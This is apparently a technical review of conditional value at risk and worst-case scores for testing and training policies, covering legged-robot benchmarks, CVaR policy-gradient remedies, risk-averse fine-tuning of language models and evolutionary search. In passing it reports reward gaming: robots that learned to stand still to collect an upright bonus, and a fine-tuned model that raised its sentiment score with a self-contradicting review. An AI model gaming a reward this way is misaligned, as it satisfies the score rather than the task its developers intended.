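These scores matter more when a designer has to accept whatever policy training produces, as when a company trains only once or its robots keep learning while they work. They matter less to someone who can train ten times, save copies of the policy along the way, and keep the best one.

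The metrics have since spread beyond robotics and games. *Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar et al., 2026) uses and extends them to compare learned policies for controlling an epidemic among 1,000 simulated people through lockdowns, vaccination and mask rules. But researchers do not yet routinely compute tail scores over training runs. Rutherford et al. and Gilewicz et al. both compute CVaR over scenarios within each run, then take the plain average over runs.

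### What a tail score leaves out

#### The cause of a failure

A low score in the quadruped benchmark can come from the robot's commands rather than from difficult ground. The commands are random and include turning, so a robot that follows them may end up too close to its starting point to count as a success. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that a Go1 robot that obeyed perfectly would succeed only about 70% of the time. Terrain-CL's success rate on Go1 was 68.6% on flat ground and 62.3% on the random terrains, so most of its recorded failures had nothing to do with terrain. This probably explains why its CVaR was so close to its mean.

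To find out which terrain features cause trouble, the researchers vary one feature at a time on otherwise flat ground and record the largest size at which the robot succeeds half the time. On Go1, this limit was 2.1 cm for gaps with both Terrain-CL and the easy version of domain randomisation. For steps, Terrain-CL had higher limits of 4.1 cm going up and 7.7 cm going down, compared with 3.5 cm and 6.1 cm for easy domain randomisation. This fits Terrain-CL's lead on the held-out terrains, which include stairs in both directions. Varying one feature at a time would miss failures that need two features, such as a step on a slope.

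#### Whether failures cluster

The mean, the minimum and CVaR ignore which scenarios are similar to each other. Suppose a tester tries ten values of floor friction. One policy fails at the two lowest values, and another fails at the third and the eighth. With pass/fail scoring, both policies have the same CVaR at every α. An owner can avoid the first policy's failures by keeping the robot off slippery floors, but has no simple rule for avoiding the second's.

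A plot of CVaR against α shows how much of the scenario grid the failures cover. If one policy scores 50 throughout its worst tenth of scenarios, and another scores 0 in its worst twentieth and 100 everywhere else, both have a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.05, the first still has a CVaR of 50, but the second has 0. The tester also needs a list of the worst scenarios and their settings to see whether the failures have anything in common.

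Simple summaries of that list may not be enough. In the navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that the number of walls and the length of the shortest path did not fully capture how hard a map was. When they looked at the maps, they found that the ones where agents succeeded only some of the time tended to require a lot of turning around obstacles.

#### Whether the failing scenarios matter

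Some scenarios in the tail may be impossible to solve. At full difficulty on Go2, the best curriculum solved 4.4% of the terrains. Gilewicz and colleagues also checked which terrains at least one of the robot's 70 trained policies had solved. Half of the terrains met this condition in the episodes used for the check, and scoring each policy only on those raised the figure to 8.6%. The worst quarter can therefore consist entirely of terrains that no policy solved, which makes CVaR at 0.25 almost useless for comparing curricula.

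In a heat map comparing two policies, the terrains where both fail cluster in the bottom left corner. The map cannot distinguish impossible terrains from those that are too hard for the current policies, some of which might be solved with a later training method.

Other scenarios in the tail are solvable but irrelevant to the people who will use the robot. A warehouse owner can ignore failures on stairs if the warehouse has no stairs, but a single failure on a loading ramp could rule a policy out. The owner can judge this from a list of the worst scenarios, but not from their average score.

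## Optimising CVaR in reinforcement learning

A designer who wants a policy that performs well in its worst outcomes can train it to optimise CVaR directly, usually with a policy-gradient method, instead of only using CVaR to test it. The basic version of this method is easy to program but can fail completely in a maze with two routes, and several research groups have tried to fix it since 2022.

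### The CVaR policy gradient

The standard method comes from a 2015 paper by Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor, *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. It aims to maximise static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole episode's return. Each update goes like this:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the returns R₁ to R_N.
2. Find q̂, the α quantile of these returns.
3. Drop every episode with a return above q̂.
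4. Make the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return falls below q̂.

As a formula, the update follows

gradient ≈ 1/(αN) · Σ over i of { 1(Rᵢ ≤ q̂) · (Rᵢ − q̂) · Σ over t of ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) }.

The factor 1(Rᵢ ≤ q̂) equals 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for the rest, and dividing by αN averages over the tail episodes. The last factor, ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ), is the direction of change in the network's parameters that most quickly makes action aᵢₜ more likely in state sᵢₜ. For tail episodes, (Rᵢ − q̂) is negative or zero, so each episode's contribution to the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction or leaves them unchanged.

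Suppose a batch has ten episodes, α is 0.3, and the three lowest returns are −60, −20 and 4. The quantile is 4, and subtracting it from each of these returns gives the three episodes weights of −64, −24 and 0. The update lowers the probability of every action in the worst episode, including any sensible ones, 2.7 times as strongly as those in the second worst. The other seven episodes have no effect. Good actions become more likely only because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

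Subtracting q̂ comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the maximum over y of y − E[(y − R)₊]/α. Changing the policy also changes the best y, but near the maximum a small change in y barely affects the value. The trainer can therefore hold y at the quantile and reduce only the average shortfall, which gives the weights above. Because q̂ comes from the same batch as the returns, the estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

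### What the update leaves out

The method uses only a fraction α of its data. With 400 episodes per update, it learns from 20 episodes when α = 0.05 and from four when α = 0.01. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a trainer could run only episodes from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the lost data.

The more serious problem is that the plain CVaR gradient discards high-return episodes whether the return came from good luck, which a cautious trainer should ignore, or from a good decision, which the agent should learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

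Despite this blindness, an agent can still improve for a long time just by doing less of whatever led to its worst episodes, but only if some episodes in the tail are worse than others.

#### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose α is 0.05 and the worst quarter of a policy's episodes all have the same return, perhaps because the robot never leaves the starting area. The quantile q̂ equals this return, so every episode in the tail has a weight of Rᵢ − q̂ = 0. The update drops every better episode, so the gradient is zero. The policy therefore stays the same, and the next batch has the same problem.

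Sampling luck offers a way out. If a batch happens to contain very few of the flat episodes, its quantile will land on a better return, and the update can then learn from the difference. If the worst β fraction of episodes all have the same return, with β greater than α, Greenberg and colleagues show that the probability of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

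With a million updates of 400 episodes each, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the bound is below one in ten million. A larger batch makes escape even less likely because its quantile estimate is more accurate.

The bound is informative only when the flat part is much wider than α. With a million updates of 400 episodes, β must exceed α by about 0.13 before the bound drops below 1. The proof also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Many training algorithms carry over momentum from earlier updates, but in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments this was not enough to restart learning.

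### The safe route in the guarded maze

Both defects appear in the maze that Greenberg and colleagues use to separate the effects of conditions from those of luck. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, plus any payment to the guard on the short route. It gains 16 points for reaching the goal.

The guard's penalty averages 6.4 points per crossing, but about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings. A guard is present in a fifth of episodes, so the worst 5% of crossings are the worst quarter of those with a guard. The penalties in those episodes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so a quarter of them exceed 32 × ln 4, or about 44, and that quarter averages 44 + 32 = 76.

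An agent on the short route has a CVaR at 0.05 below −60, since it gains 16, loses 76 and also loses reward for its steps. An agent that wanders without reaching the guard or the goal always gets −32. An agent that takes the long route gets at least 16 − 32 = −16. By CVaR, the long route is best, aimless wandering is second and the short route is third.

Training with the plain CVaR gradient got stuck on a policy that wandered. At one point 90% of episodes ended with the same return of −32. The agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 20 of 400, so the update never used them. Starting from a policy already trained on the mean did not help either, because that policy was more likely to take the short route.

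### Starting with the mean and oversampling bad conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. The first is a soft risk level: the update starts with α′ = 1, which uses every episode, and lowers α′ linearly to the real α over the first 80% of training. In the maze, with 250 updates and α = 0.05, α′ is 0.525 after 100 updates and 0.05 from update 200 onwards, so the agent can learn early in training that reaching the goal is rewarded.

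By itself, this would teach the agent the short route, which has the better mean. CeSoR therefore also uses a sampler to control training conditions, such as the guard's frequency and average payment. After each batch, the sampler shifts these settings towards those of the low-return episodes, so the agent meets the guard more often and pays more. One episode in five still uses the original settings, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves.

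Importance weights correct for the oversampling. If the sampler raises the guard's frequency from 20% to 40%, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and each episode without one gets 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. CeSoR keeps these weights between 0.2 and 5 so that a few episodes don't dominate.

In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when it trained with both the soft risk level and the sampler. With the soft risk level alone, it learned the short route, and with the sampler alone, it remained blind to success.

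In a driving game, the agent follows a car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. Training with the plain CVaR gradient gave a worse CVaR than ordinary training on the mean. In a third task, assigning servers to user requests, the plain CVaR gradient method kept eight servers running all the time, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when demand rose.

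Greenberg and colleagues base their error bars on the spread of returns across test episodes, which does not show how much the results vary between training runs. The main practical limit is that someone must be able to control the training conditions and know which ones to vary. This is easy in a simulator with a setting for guards, but hard for a robot learning on a real street.

### Mixing in a policy trained on the mean

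In a 2024 paper, Yudong Luo, Yangchen Pan and others build a cautious policy by mixing a policy trained to maximise mean return with a second, adjustable one. The agent then doesn't have to learn basic skills, such as how to keep a lander upright, from its few worst episodes.

Mixing works well when the cautious action and the mean-maximising action are the same in most states, but it can fail when they conflict. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested mixing on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently. They changed the rewards so that landing on the right earned 70 more points on average but came with a large random bonus or penalty. The mixture learned to land on the right, like the policy trained on the mean.

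### Capping the returns

Mead and colleagues propose keeping every episode in the update but treating any return R above a cap C as exactly C. The trainer then maximises the ordinary average of min(R, C). An agent still gets more reward for a success than for a failure, but no extra reward for an unusually large success.

They prove that if the cap C is the α quantile of the best CVaR policy's outcomes, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR. The proof splits a policy's outcomes at level α. The worst α fraction contributes at most α times the best attainable CVaR, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the same capped average must have the same CVaR.

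Suppose the long route in the guarded maze takes 16 steps and the short one takes 8. The long route always returns 0, so the correct cap is 0.

| Behaviour | Average return | Average with returns capped at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.6 | −5 |
| Long route | 0 | 0 |
| Wandering | −32 | −32 |

Training on the plain average favours the short route. The cap removes the 8 points the short route earns when there is no guard but keeps its losses when there is one, so the long route scores higher. If the cap were −32, the long route and wandering would tie, and the gradient would vanish again.

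#### Finding the cap

The correct cap depends on a policy that the trainer has not found yet. Mead and colleagues start with a guess and, after every update, move the cap part of the way towards the current policy's quantile. They also set a floor for the cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe floor, since it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed that policy's quantile. They usually set the floor slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing, which prevents the tie with wandering.

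The agent's state includes the total reward so far, and at each step the agent receives min(total after the step, C) − min(total before it, C). With C as the target and no discounting, this equals the reward that Muni and colleagues' method gives for reducing the remaining shortfall. Rewarding every step makes it easier to learn which actions helped than applying a single weight to the whole episode.

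#### Results and sensitivity

Mead and colleagues made the guarded maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on step costs, so that wandering was no longer a comfortable second best. They compared return capping with the plain gradient and with a stronger version built on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each change to the policy. Each method had six training runs at α = 0.05:

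| Method | Long route | Short route | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a simpler version of the maze, return capping and the PPO method both found the long route every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps. In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the mean but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. The plain gradient learned to bet almost nothing, while return capping found a cautious policy that still made a profit.

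Return capping is sensitive to the floor, however. In both mazes, the theoretically correct floor led the agent to the short route, while a much lower one worked. This is probably because, as the table above shows, with a cap of 0, switching from wandering to the short route gains 27 points, while switching from the short route to one twice as long gains only 5. An agent that finds the short route first therefore has little reason to keep exploring. In the betting game, the theoretically correct floor gave the best results. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing floor was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a policy trained on the mean, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps. A trainer may therefore have to try several floors.

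### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels below α, and maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two terms have the same value for every policy, so the best policy is unchanged, but the quantile term has a different gradient, which uses all the data.

This is possible because quantiles, unlike CVaR, allow the step-by-step decomposition that Hau and colleagues proved valid. A second network predicts the quantiles of the future return from each state. For each episode, the algorithm:

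1. draws a level between 0 and α and looks up the predicted quantile for the starting state
2. subtracts each reward from this number as the episode goes on, and finds the level at which the next state's predicted quantile matches what is left
3. gives each action credit according to whether the result was above or below the predicted quantile
4. adds the resulting gradient to the plain CVaR gradient.

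At level 0.1, for example, an action gets a credit of +0.1 when the result beats the prediction and −0.9 when it falls short. If the prediction is right, the result beats it 90% of the time and the credits average zero. An action that beats the prediction more often than that becomes more likely. The agent can therefore learn from episodes that end well, but bad results still carry more weight.

The method needs no control over the training conditions and no cap, but its theoretical basis is weaker. Luo and Delage train a policy that sees only the current state, and nobody has proved that their quantile updates converge to the best such policy. A trainer can shrink the quantile term to zero over time, which restores the guarantees of the plain CVaR gradient.

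#### The 2026 comparison

Luo and Delage compared their method with four other CVaR methods and with ordinary training on the mean, using ten training runs per task. One of the four, predictive CVaR-PG from 2024, multiplies each reward by the estimated chance that the current episode will end in the tail. The tasks were a maze with a risky short route (α = 0.1), Lunar Lander with noisy rewards on the right (α = 0.2), and pole balancing with noisy rewards on one side (α = 0.2).

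| Method | Maze | Lunar Lander | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Failed | Learned slowly | Avoided the noise but learned slowly |
| Predictive CVaR-PG | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, often in the noisy area |
| Policy mixing | Not tested | Slightly better than the plain gradient | Faster than the plain gradient, slower than the rest |
| Return capping | High return, safe route in only some runs | High return, less cautious | High return, often in the noisy area |
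| Quantile gradients | Safe route, quickly and reliably | Nearly always landed on the left | High return and avoided the noise |

Quantile gradients are the strongest general method in this comparison, but the setup may have disadvantaged the plain gradient and return capping. Each update used only 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the plain gradient had at most two episodes to learn from. Luo and Delage also note that the theoretically correct cap is known for their maze. If they used that cap for return capping, they may have chosen the setting that worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes.

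The noise in Lunar Lander and in pole balancing averages zero, so avoiding it need not lower the mean return. Mead and colleagues therefore added their 70 points, because without them a policy that always lands on the left can be best by both scores. Only the maze tests whether an agent will give up average return for a better tail. Luo and Delage left out CeSoR because it needs control over the conditions, so a designer with a good simulator still has no direct comparison between the two methods.

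### Training on generated bad episodes

CeSoR finds bad episodes by changing the conditions, while Adversarial Diffusion (Foffano et al.) generates them with a learned model. Adversarial Diffusion uses the fact that CVaR is the worst mean that can be obtained by reweighting whole episodes when the weights are capped. If a trainer could sample from that worst-case reweighting, every episode would come from the tail and be useful for training.

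The generator is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many small steps until a complete episode remains. Building a whole episode at once avoids the errors that accumulate when a model predicts one time step after another. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the episodes.
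2. Train the diffusion model to produce similar episodes, and train another network to predict an episode's return.
3. Generate new episodes, nudging each denoising step in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Improve the policy on the generated episodes.

The size of the nudges depends on α. Foffano and colleagues divide the permitted factor of 1/α equally among the denoising steps. At α = 0.05 the permitted factor is 20, so with ten steps each may contribute a factor of about 1.35 (1.35¹⁰ ≈ 20). The nudges use an approximation in which an episode's weight falls exponentially as its return rises.

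Under the learned model, the cap keeps the generated episodes' average return from falling below the policy's CVaR. The average could still be higher if the nudges point in a poor direction, so the policy may train on a milder tail than the chosen α suggests.

Foffano and colleagues trained agents on five simulated robots with fixed physics, then tested them with changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. Adversarial Diffusion kept higher average returns than the other methods in most of these tests. Under the original physics, it scored 4,358 on a two-legged walker, and PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it builds on, scored 3,489. On the hopper it scored 3,280, slightly below PolyGRAD's 3,347. All these scores are average returns, so the tests with changed physics show robustness but do not directly show how much CVaR improved.

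Returns fell under extreme changes on some robots. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the generated episodes are difficult but still plausible under the training physics, so they rarely resemble what happens when a robot's mass changes drastically. This fits the general limit of capped reweighting, which cannot create events that have zero probability under the model.

### Fine-tuning language models for the tail

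Developers use similar methods to make language models less likely to produce harmful text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers prompts, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the average score. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its original behaviour. The usual argument for training on CVaR instead is that harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

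Here a prompt corresponds to a scenario and a response to an episode. The tail can therefore contain difficult prompts, unlucky responses or both, and published methods differ in which they include.

#### The worst responses in a batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, generate one response to each prompt in a batch and update the model only on the lowest-scoring ones. A low score can come from a difficult prompt or an unlucky response, and the method does not separate the two. Like CeSoR, it starts by training on the whole batch and gradually reduces the share to α. They start from a model already trained on positive or harmless text so that it produces some good responses from the beginning.

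The experiments measure something slightly different, the average score on the most negative or toxic prompts. In one task, GPT-2 had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44 with the risk-averse version. This is weak evidence, because the gap is only about twice its standard error and each method had three training runs. Two toxicity tasks give better evidence. Scores for avoiding toxic text rose from 1.69 to 2.06 in one and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other, and varied much less between runs.

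The gains came with slightly less fluent models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 in the film-review task. It also rose steadily as α fell:

| α | Reward on 5,000 test samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

The reward on the whole test sample also rises as α falls, which is odd because a smaller α gives less weight to ordinary outcomes. Training on the worst responses may have pushed the model further from its original behaviour, which raised its scores everywhere and made it less fluent. In that case, some of the gain on difficult prompts would come from stronger optimisation instead of caution.

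A response can also score higher but be worse. In one example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off as it turns to the acting. The risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The sentiment score is +0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, but the review contradicts itself.

#### The worst responses to each prompt

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. They attribute the same objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, whose algorithm instead ranks responses across the whole batch.

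The difference matters when the model always answers a prompt badly. Like any score that takes CVaR within each scenario and then averages across scenarios, Liu and colleagues' objective rewards consistency on each prompt but can leave a few prompts unsolved.

The main aim is to let a user choose α after training. The model receives α along with the prompt and uses it to blend five sets of adjustments to its parameters. During training, the algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, and a small network predicts the best Rockafellar–Uryasev target for that prompt and α. All responses above the target get the same credit, as in return capping, while those below it lose credit in proportion to their shortfall. The adjustments add about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

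The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters. They trained it at five levels of α and tested it at levels in between. In this table, higher scores are better:

| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
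| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model does almost as well as the separate ones. On safety, however, the model trained only at α = 0.1 is nearly as good at both levels, so a developer could always use that model and would gain little from adjustable caution. There is a trade-off on the film reviews, where the most cautious model loses about 0.1 at α = 0.8, but the size of that loss is uncertain because the standard deviations are about 0.2 to 0.26 over five runs.

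#### Failures too rare to appear in a batch

CVaR training needs examples of failure to learn from, but a model that causes harm once in a million responses will almost never produce a harmful one in a batch of a few hundred. In a widely used product, such a failure could still happen thousands of times a day. As ordinary training makes bad responses rarer, it worsens this problem by giving the algorithm fewer chances to reduce their probability directly.

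*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model to find these responses by generating text that scores badly but that the first model might plausibly write. The training algorithm then lowers the probability of that text in the first model while continuing to raise the average reward. The second model's target multiplies the first model's probability of each response by exp(−β × reward), the same kind of exponential weighting that guides Adversarial Diffusion.

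In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. It needs about twice as many samples per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates for a fair comparison. The test demonstrates the mechanism, but it used only one prompt and very short completions, so it gives little evidence of how well a second model could search the much larger space of full-length answers.

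## Worst-case and CVaR fitness in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search can use the minimum or CVaR as its fitness without the new update rule that a policy-gradient method needs. But these scores cause other problems, mainly ties, noise and extra computation.

### Which candidates survive

Fitness determines which candidates survive to produce the next generation. If the population consists of policies A, B and C and only one can survive, selecting by the mean keeps A, while selecting by the minimum keeps B. Selecting by CVaR keeps B when α is below 0.5 and A when it is above. Later candidates all descend from the survivors, so a search that discards B also loses whatever B does to stay upright on the slippery floor, and has to discover it again.

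Evolution strategies, the family that includes CMA-ES, instead use the ranking to move a central policy towards the best of its random variations.

### Average and worst-case fitness against an opponent

The choice of fitness can decide whether a search succeeds at all, as Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023) prove in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*. They study competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other and each candidate's scenarios are its current opponents. In their problem, one side picks a whole number x and the other picks a whole number y. Apart from a constant, the first side's payoff is

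(x − x*)(y − y*),

which the first side tries to raise and the second to lower. The equilibrium is at x = x* and y = y*, where neither side can gain by moving.

The algorithm keeps one parent on each side. In every generation, it makes several mutated copies of each parent, plays each copy against all the copies on the other side, and selects the fittest copy on each side as the next parent. A copy's fitness is either its average or its worst payoff in these games.

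Suppose the opponents' numbers are 1 below y* and 3 above it. Three candidates for x then score as follows.

| Position relative to x* | Payoff against −1 | Payoff against +3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | −2 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Worst-payoff fitness selects the candidate at the equilibrium, while average fitness selects the one above it. Average fitness depends on the opponents only through their average position. If that position is above y*, the candidate with the largest x scores highest, however far it is from x*.

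The two parents therefore circle the equilibrium. For most of each lap, one parent approaches its equilibrium number about as fast as the other moves away. When a parent crosses its equilibrium number, however, average fitness tends to move the pair further out, so each lap is wider than the last. The algorithm almost always needs a number of generations that grows exponentially with d, the parents' combined starting distance from the equilibrium.

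With worst-payoff fitness, the parents still circle, but they move inwards when the opponents lie on both sides of y*, because every candidate away from x* then loses to at least one opponent. The proof covers a version that spaces its copies evenly, up to r steps either side of the parent. This version needs at most d²/r − r generations on average, which is 1,995 for d = 100 and r = 5.

Hevia Fajardo and Lehre also ran the algorithm with random mutations on whole numbers, real numbers and strings of bits, 100 times per setting. The number of games grew more slowly than d² with worst-payoff fitness, but grew extremely fast with average fitness, even for single-digit distances.

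This result strongly supports worst-case fitness in one simple game, but the paper leaves open whether it extends to other games that produce cycles. It provides little evidence about a fixed scenario grid, because the circling happens when the opponents change, whereas the mean over a fixed grid is the same target in every generation.

Coevolution can also fail on easy problems. *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle* (Akimoto, Miyauchi and Maki, 2021) reports that existing coevolutionary methods did not converge even on smooth, bowl-shaped problems with a single equilibrium.

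### Ties

The minimum often cannot rank candidates at the start of a search. If a fall scores 0 and every early candidate falls on at least one of 100 floors, they all have a fitness of 0 and selection is random. If one of the floors is unsolvable, selection stays random for the whole search. This is the evolutionary counterpart of blindness to success.

CVaR can break the tie if its tail includes more than the scenarios that every policy fails. Rewarding partial progress, such as the distance covered before a fall, also helps.

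### Lucky candidates

Suppose one candidate succeeds 90% of the time on each of 100 floors and another succeeds 85% of the time, with five rollouts per floor. The mean ranks the better candidate first in about 99% of tests. The minimum does so in only about 71%, with ties broken at random, because it depends on the unluckiest floor. CVaR at α = 0.1 is right about 90% of the time. (The mean has an easy job here because the two candidates differ equally on every floor.)

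Much of the luck in fitness scores comes from giving candidates different tests. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, evolved controllers that balance two poles on a moving cart. When each trial started from a random position, some controllers scored well because they happened to get easy starts. Pagliuca then judged them on eight fixed starting positions, which separated the good controllers from the lucky ones. A search that always used the same eight might produce controllers that work only from those positions. A reasonable compromise is to draw new scenarios for each generation and test every candidate in that generation on the same ones.

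#### How much noise evolution tolerates

Evolution strategies can make progress with very noisy rankings. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) evolved neural-network controllers for five simulated robots whose starting posture varied at random. They scored each population twice and measured how far candidates moved in the ranking. Candidates for the hopper moved about ten places on average, compared with about 13 between two unrelated rankings of 40 candidates, so the signal was 25% of what a noiseless ranking would give. For a two-legged humanoid, the signal was 3%.

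The search still produced good walkers or hoppers in four of the five tasks. The humanoid failed at first, but it learned to walk in most runs after the researchers reduced the variation in posture from 0.1 to 0.03.

More accurate fitness estimates did not always help. Carvalho and Nolfi averaged fitness over up to ten episodes per candidate and extended the search in proportion. The hopper, the humanoid and a four-legged robot improved, the cheetah showed no clear change, and the two-legged walker got worse. They suggest that averaging favoured mediocre but reliable walkers.

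That explanation is untested, but it fits how noisy selection works. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while another scores 100 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. Their means are equal, but the second wins 80% of single-episode comparisons. A search that runs one episode per candidate can therefore favour the inconsistent policies that a tail score is meant to remove.

### The cost of a full grid

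A search with 64 candidates, 100 scenarios and five rollouts per scenario runs 32,000 episodes in every generation. Estimating mean fitness takes far fewer, because five episodes per candidate in randomly drawn scenarios, or 320 in total, give an unbiased estimate. But those five episodes will usually miss the candidate's worst scenario.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) reduces the cost by testing candidates only on scenarios that are currently hard. It works like this:

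1. Start with a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. Run the central policy on all of them and pick out those with the worst combinations of low return and broken safety rules.
3. Test random variations of the policy on these scenarios only, and move the policy towards the better variations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until progress stops, then test the policy on new random scenarios.
5. Add any failures to the set and start again from step 2. If there are none, stop.

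If ten of the 100 scenarios count as hard, a generation needs 500 episodes to find them and 3,200 to test the 64 variations on them, about a ninth of the episodes needed to test every variation on all 100 scenarios. But a variation that fixes the hard scenarios may break an easy one, and the search detects this only when it next runs the central policy on the whole set.

The first round of training averages over the hard scenarios, and later rounds use the worst result. Averaging over a hard subset is close to CVaR, except that the central policy's results determine which scenarios count as the tail for every variation. Curcio and colleagues do not report results for either rule alone, so we can't tell which fitness works better.

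#### What the certificate covers

The final test guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the policy breaks a safety rule or falls short of a stated return in at most 1% of scenarios. The humanoid could therefore still fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although Curcio and colleagues write that it never falls, whatever its initial state. The scenarios are random starting states, in some experiments with 1% noise on the sensors and motors, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes such as a heavier torso or a slippery floor.

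A 1% limit is still hard to meet. Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of the test to 25 published policies for four robots, and 19 failed. The table shows the returns that SMC-ES certified alongside the highest average returns in the literature they cite.

| Robot | Certified return, SMC-ES | Best published average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |
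| Two-legged walker | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Four-legged ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |

A certified minimum is much harder to achieve than an average, so the first three results are impressive. The ant's result may mean that caution greatly reduces its performance, or simply that the search was weaker.

Training the hopper took a lot of computation, about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with 4 to 18 hours on one graphics card for ordinary reinforcement learning. With up to 1,000 processors running in parallel, it finished in seven and a half hours.

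### Gradually harder scenarios

Starting with easy scenarios should reduce ties because some early candidates will succeed, but the evidence is mixed. Carvalho and Nolfi tried increasing the noise on the robots' actions during each episode or from one generation to the next, and neither schedule beat a constant noise level.

Both schedules raised the noise at a fixed rate, regardless of how well the robots performed. Terrain-CL, which did well by both mean and CVaR in the quadruped benchmark, raises the difficulty only when enough robots succeed. That difference may matter, but Terrain-CL used reinforcement learning, so the two results are not directly comparable.

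When the reward included a bonus for staying upright, many robots learned to stand still and collect it. Strong action noise from the start made this less likely, and the resulting robots scored better even in tests with very little noise.

### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 for evolving programs, compares candidates one scenario at a time instead of combining their scores. To choose each parent, it shuffles the scenarios and keeps only the candidates with the best score in the first one. It repeats this with the remaining candidates in each following scenario until one candidate remains or the scenarios run out. Because the order changes for each parent, a candidate that is the best in one rare scenario has a chance to reproduce even if its mean and minimum scores are poor.

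Lexicase selection preserves useful specialists, but it does not select for the best worst case. Suppose C, one of the policies that can handle the slippery floor, scores 95 there. Lexicase selection picks A when any of the other nine scenarios comes first, and C when the slippery floor does. It never picks B, which has the highest minimum score but is not the best in any scenario.

A common variant for numerical scores keeps every candidate within some margin of the best. B still never survives with a margin of 10 points, but it always survives with a margin of 20, because it is never more than 20 points behind the leader, while A and C each drop out at a scenario where they do badly. The margin therefore has much the same role as α and is no easier to choose.

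### Docking a ship in uncertain wind

Some conditions, such as wind, vary continuously, so a designer cannot list every scenario. Akimoto and colleagues evolved a controller that steers a ship to a position beside its berth in winds of up to 0.5 metres per second from any direction. Their method, Adversarial-CMA-ES, repeatedly searches for the best controller for the current wind and the worst wind for the current controller, then moves part of the way towards both.

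A controller evolved without wind often hit the berth in a wind of 0.5 metres per second, while the controller from Adversarial-CMA-ES avoided collisions in every wind direction. This shows the value of including wind in the search, but not that worst-case fitness works better than mean fitness over many winds, because the first controller was evolved without any wind.

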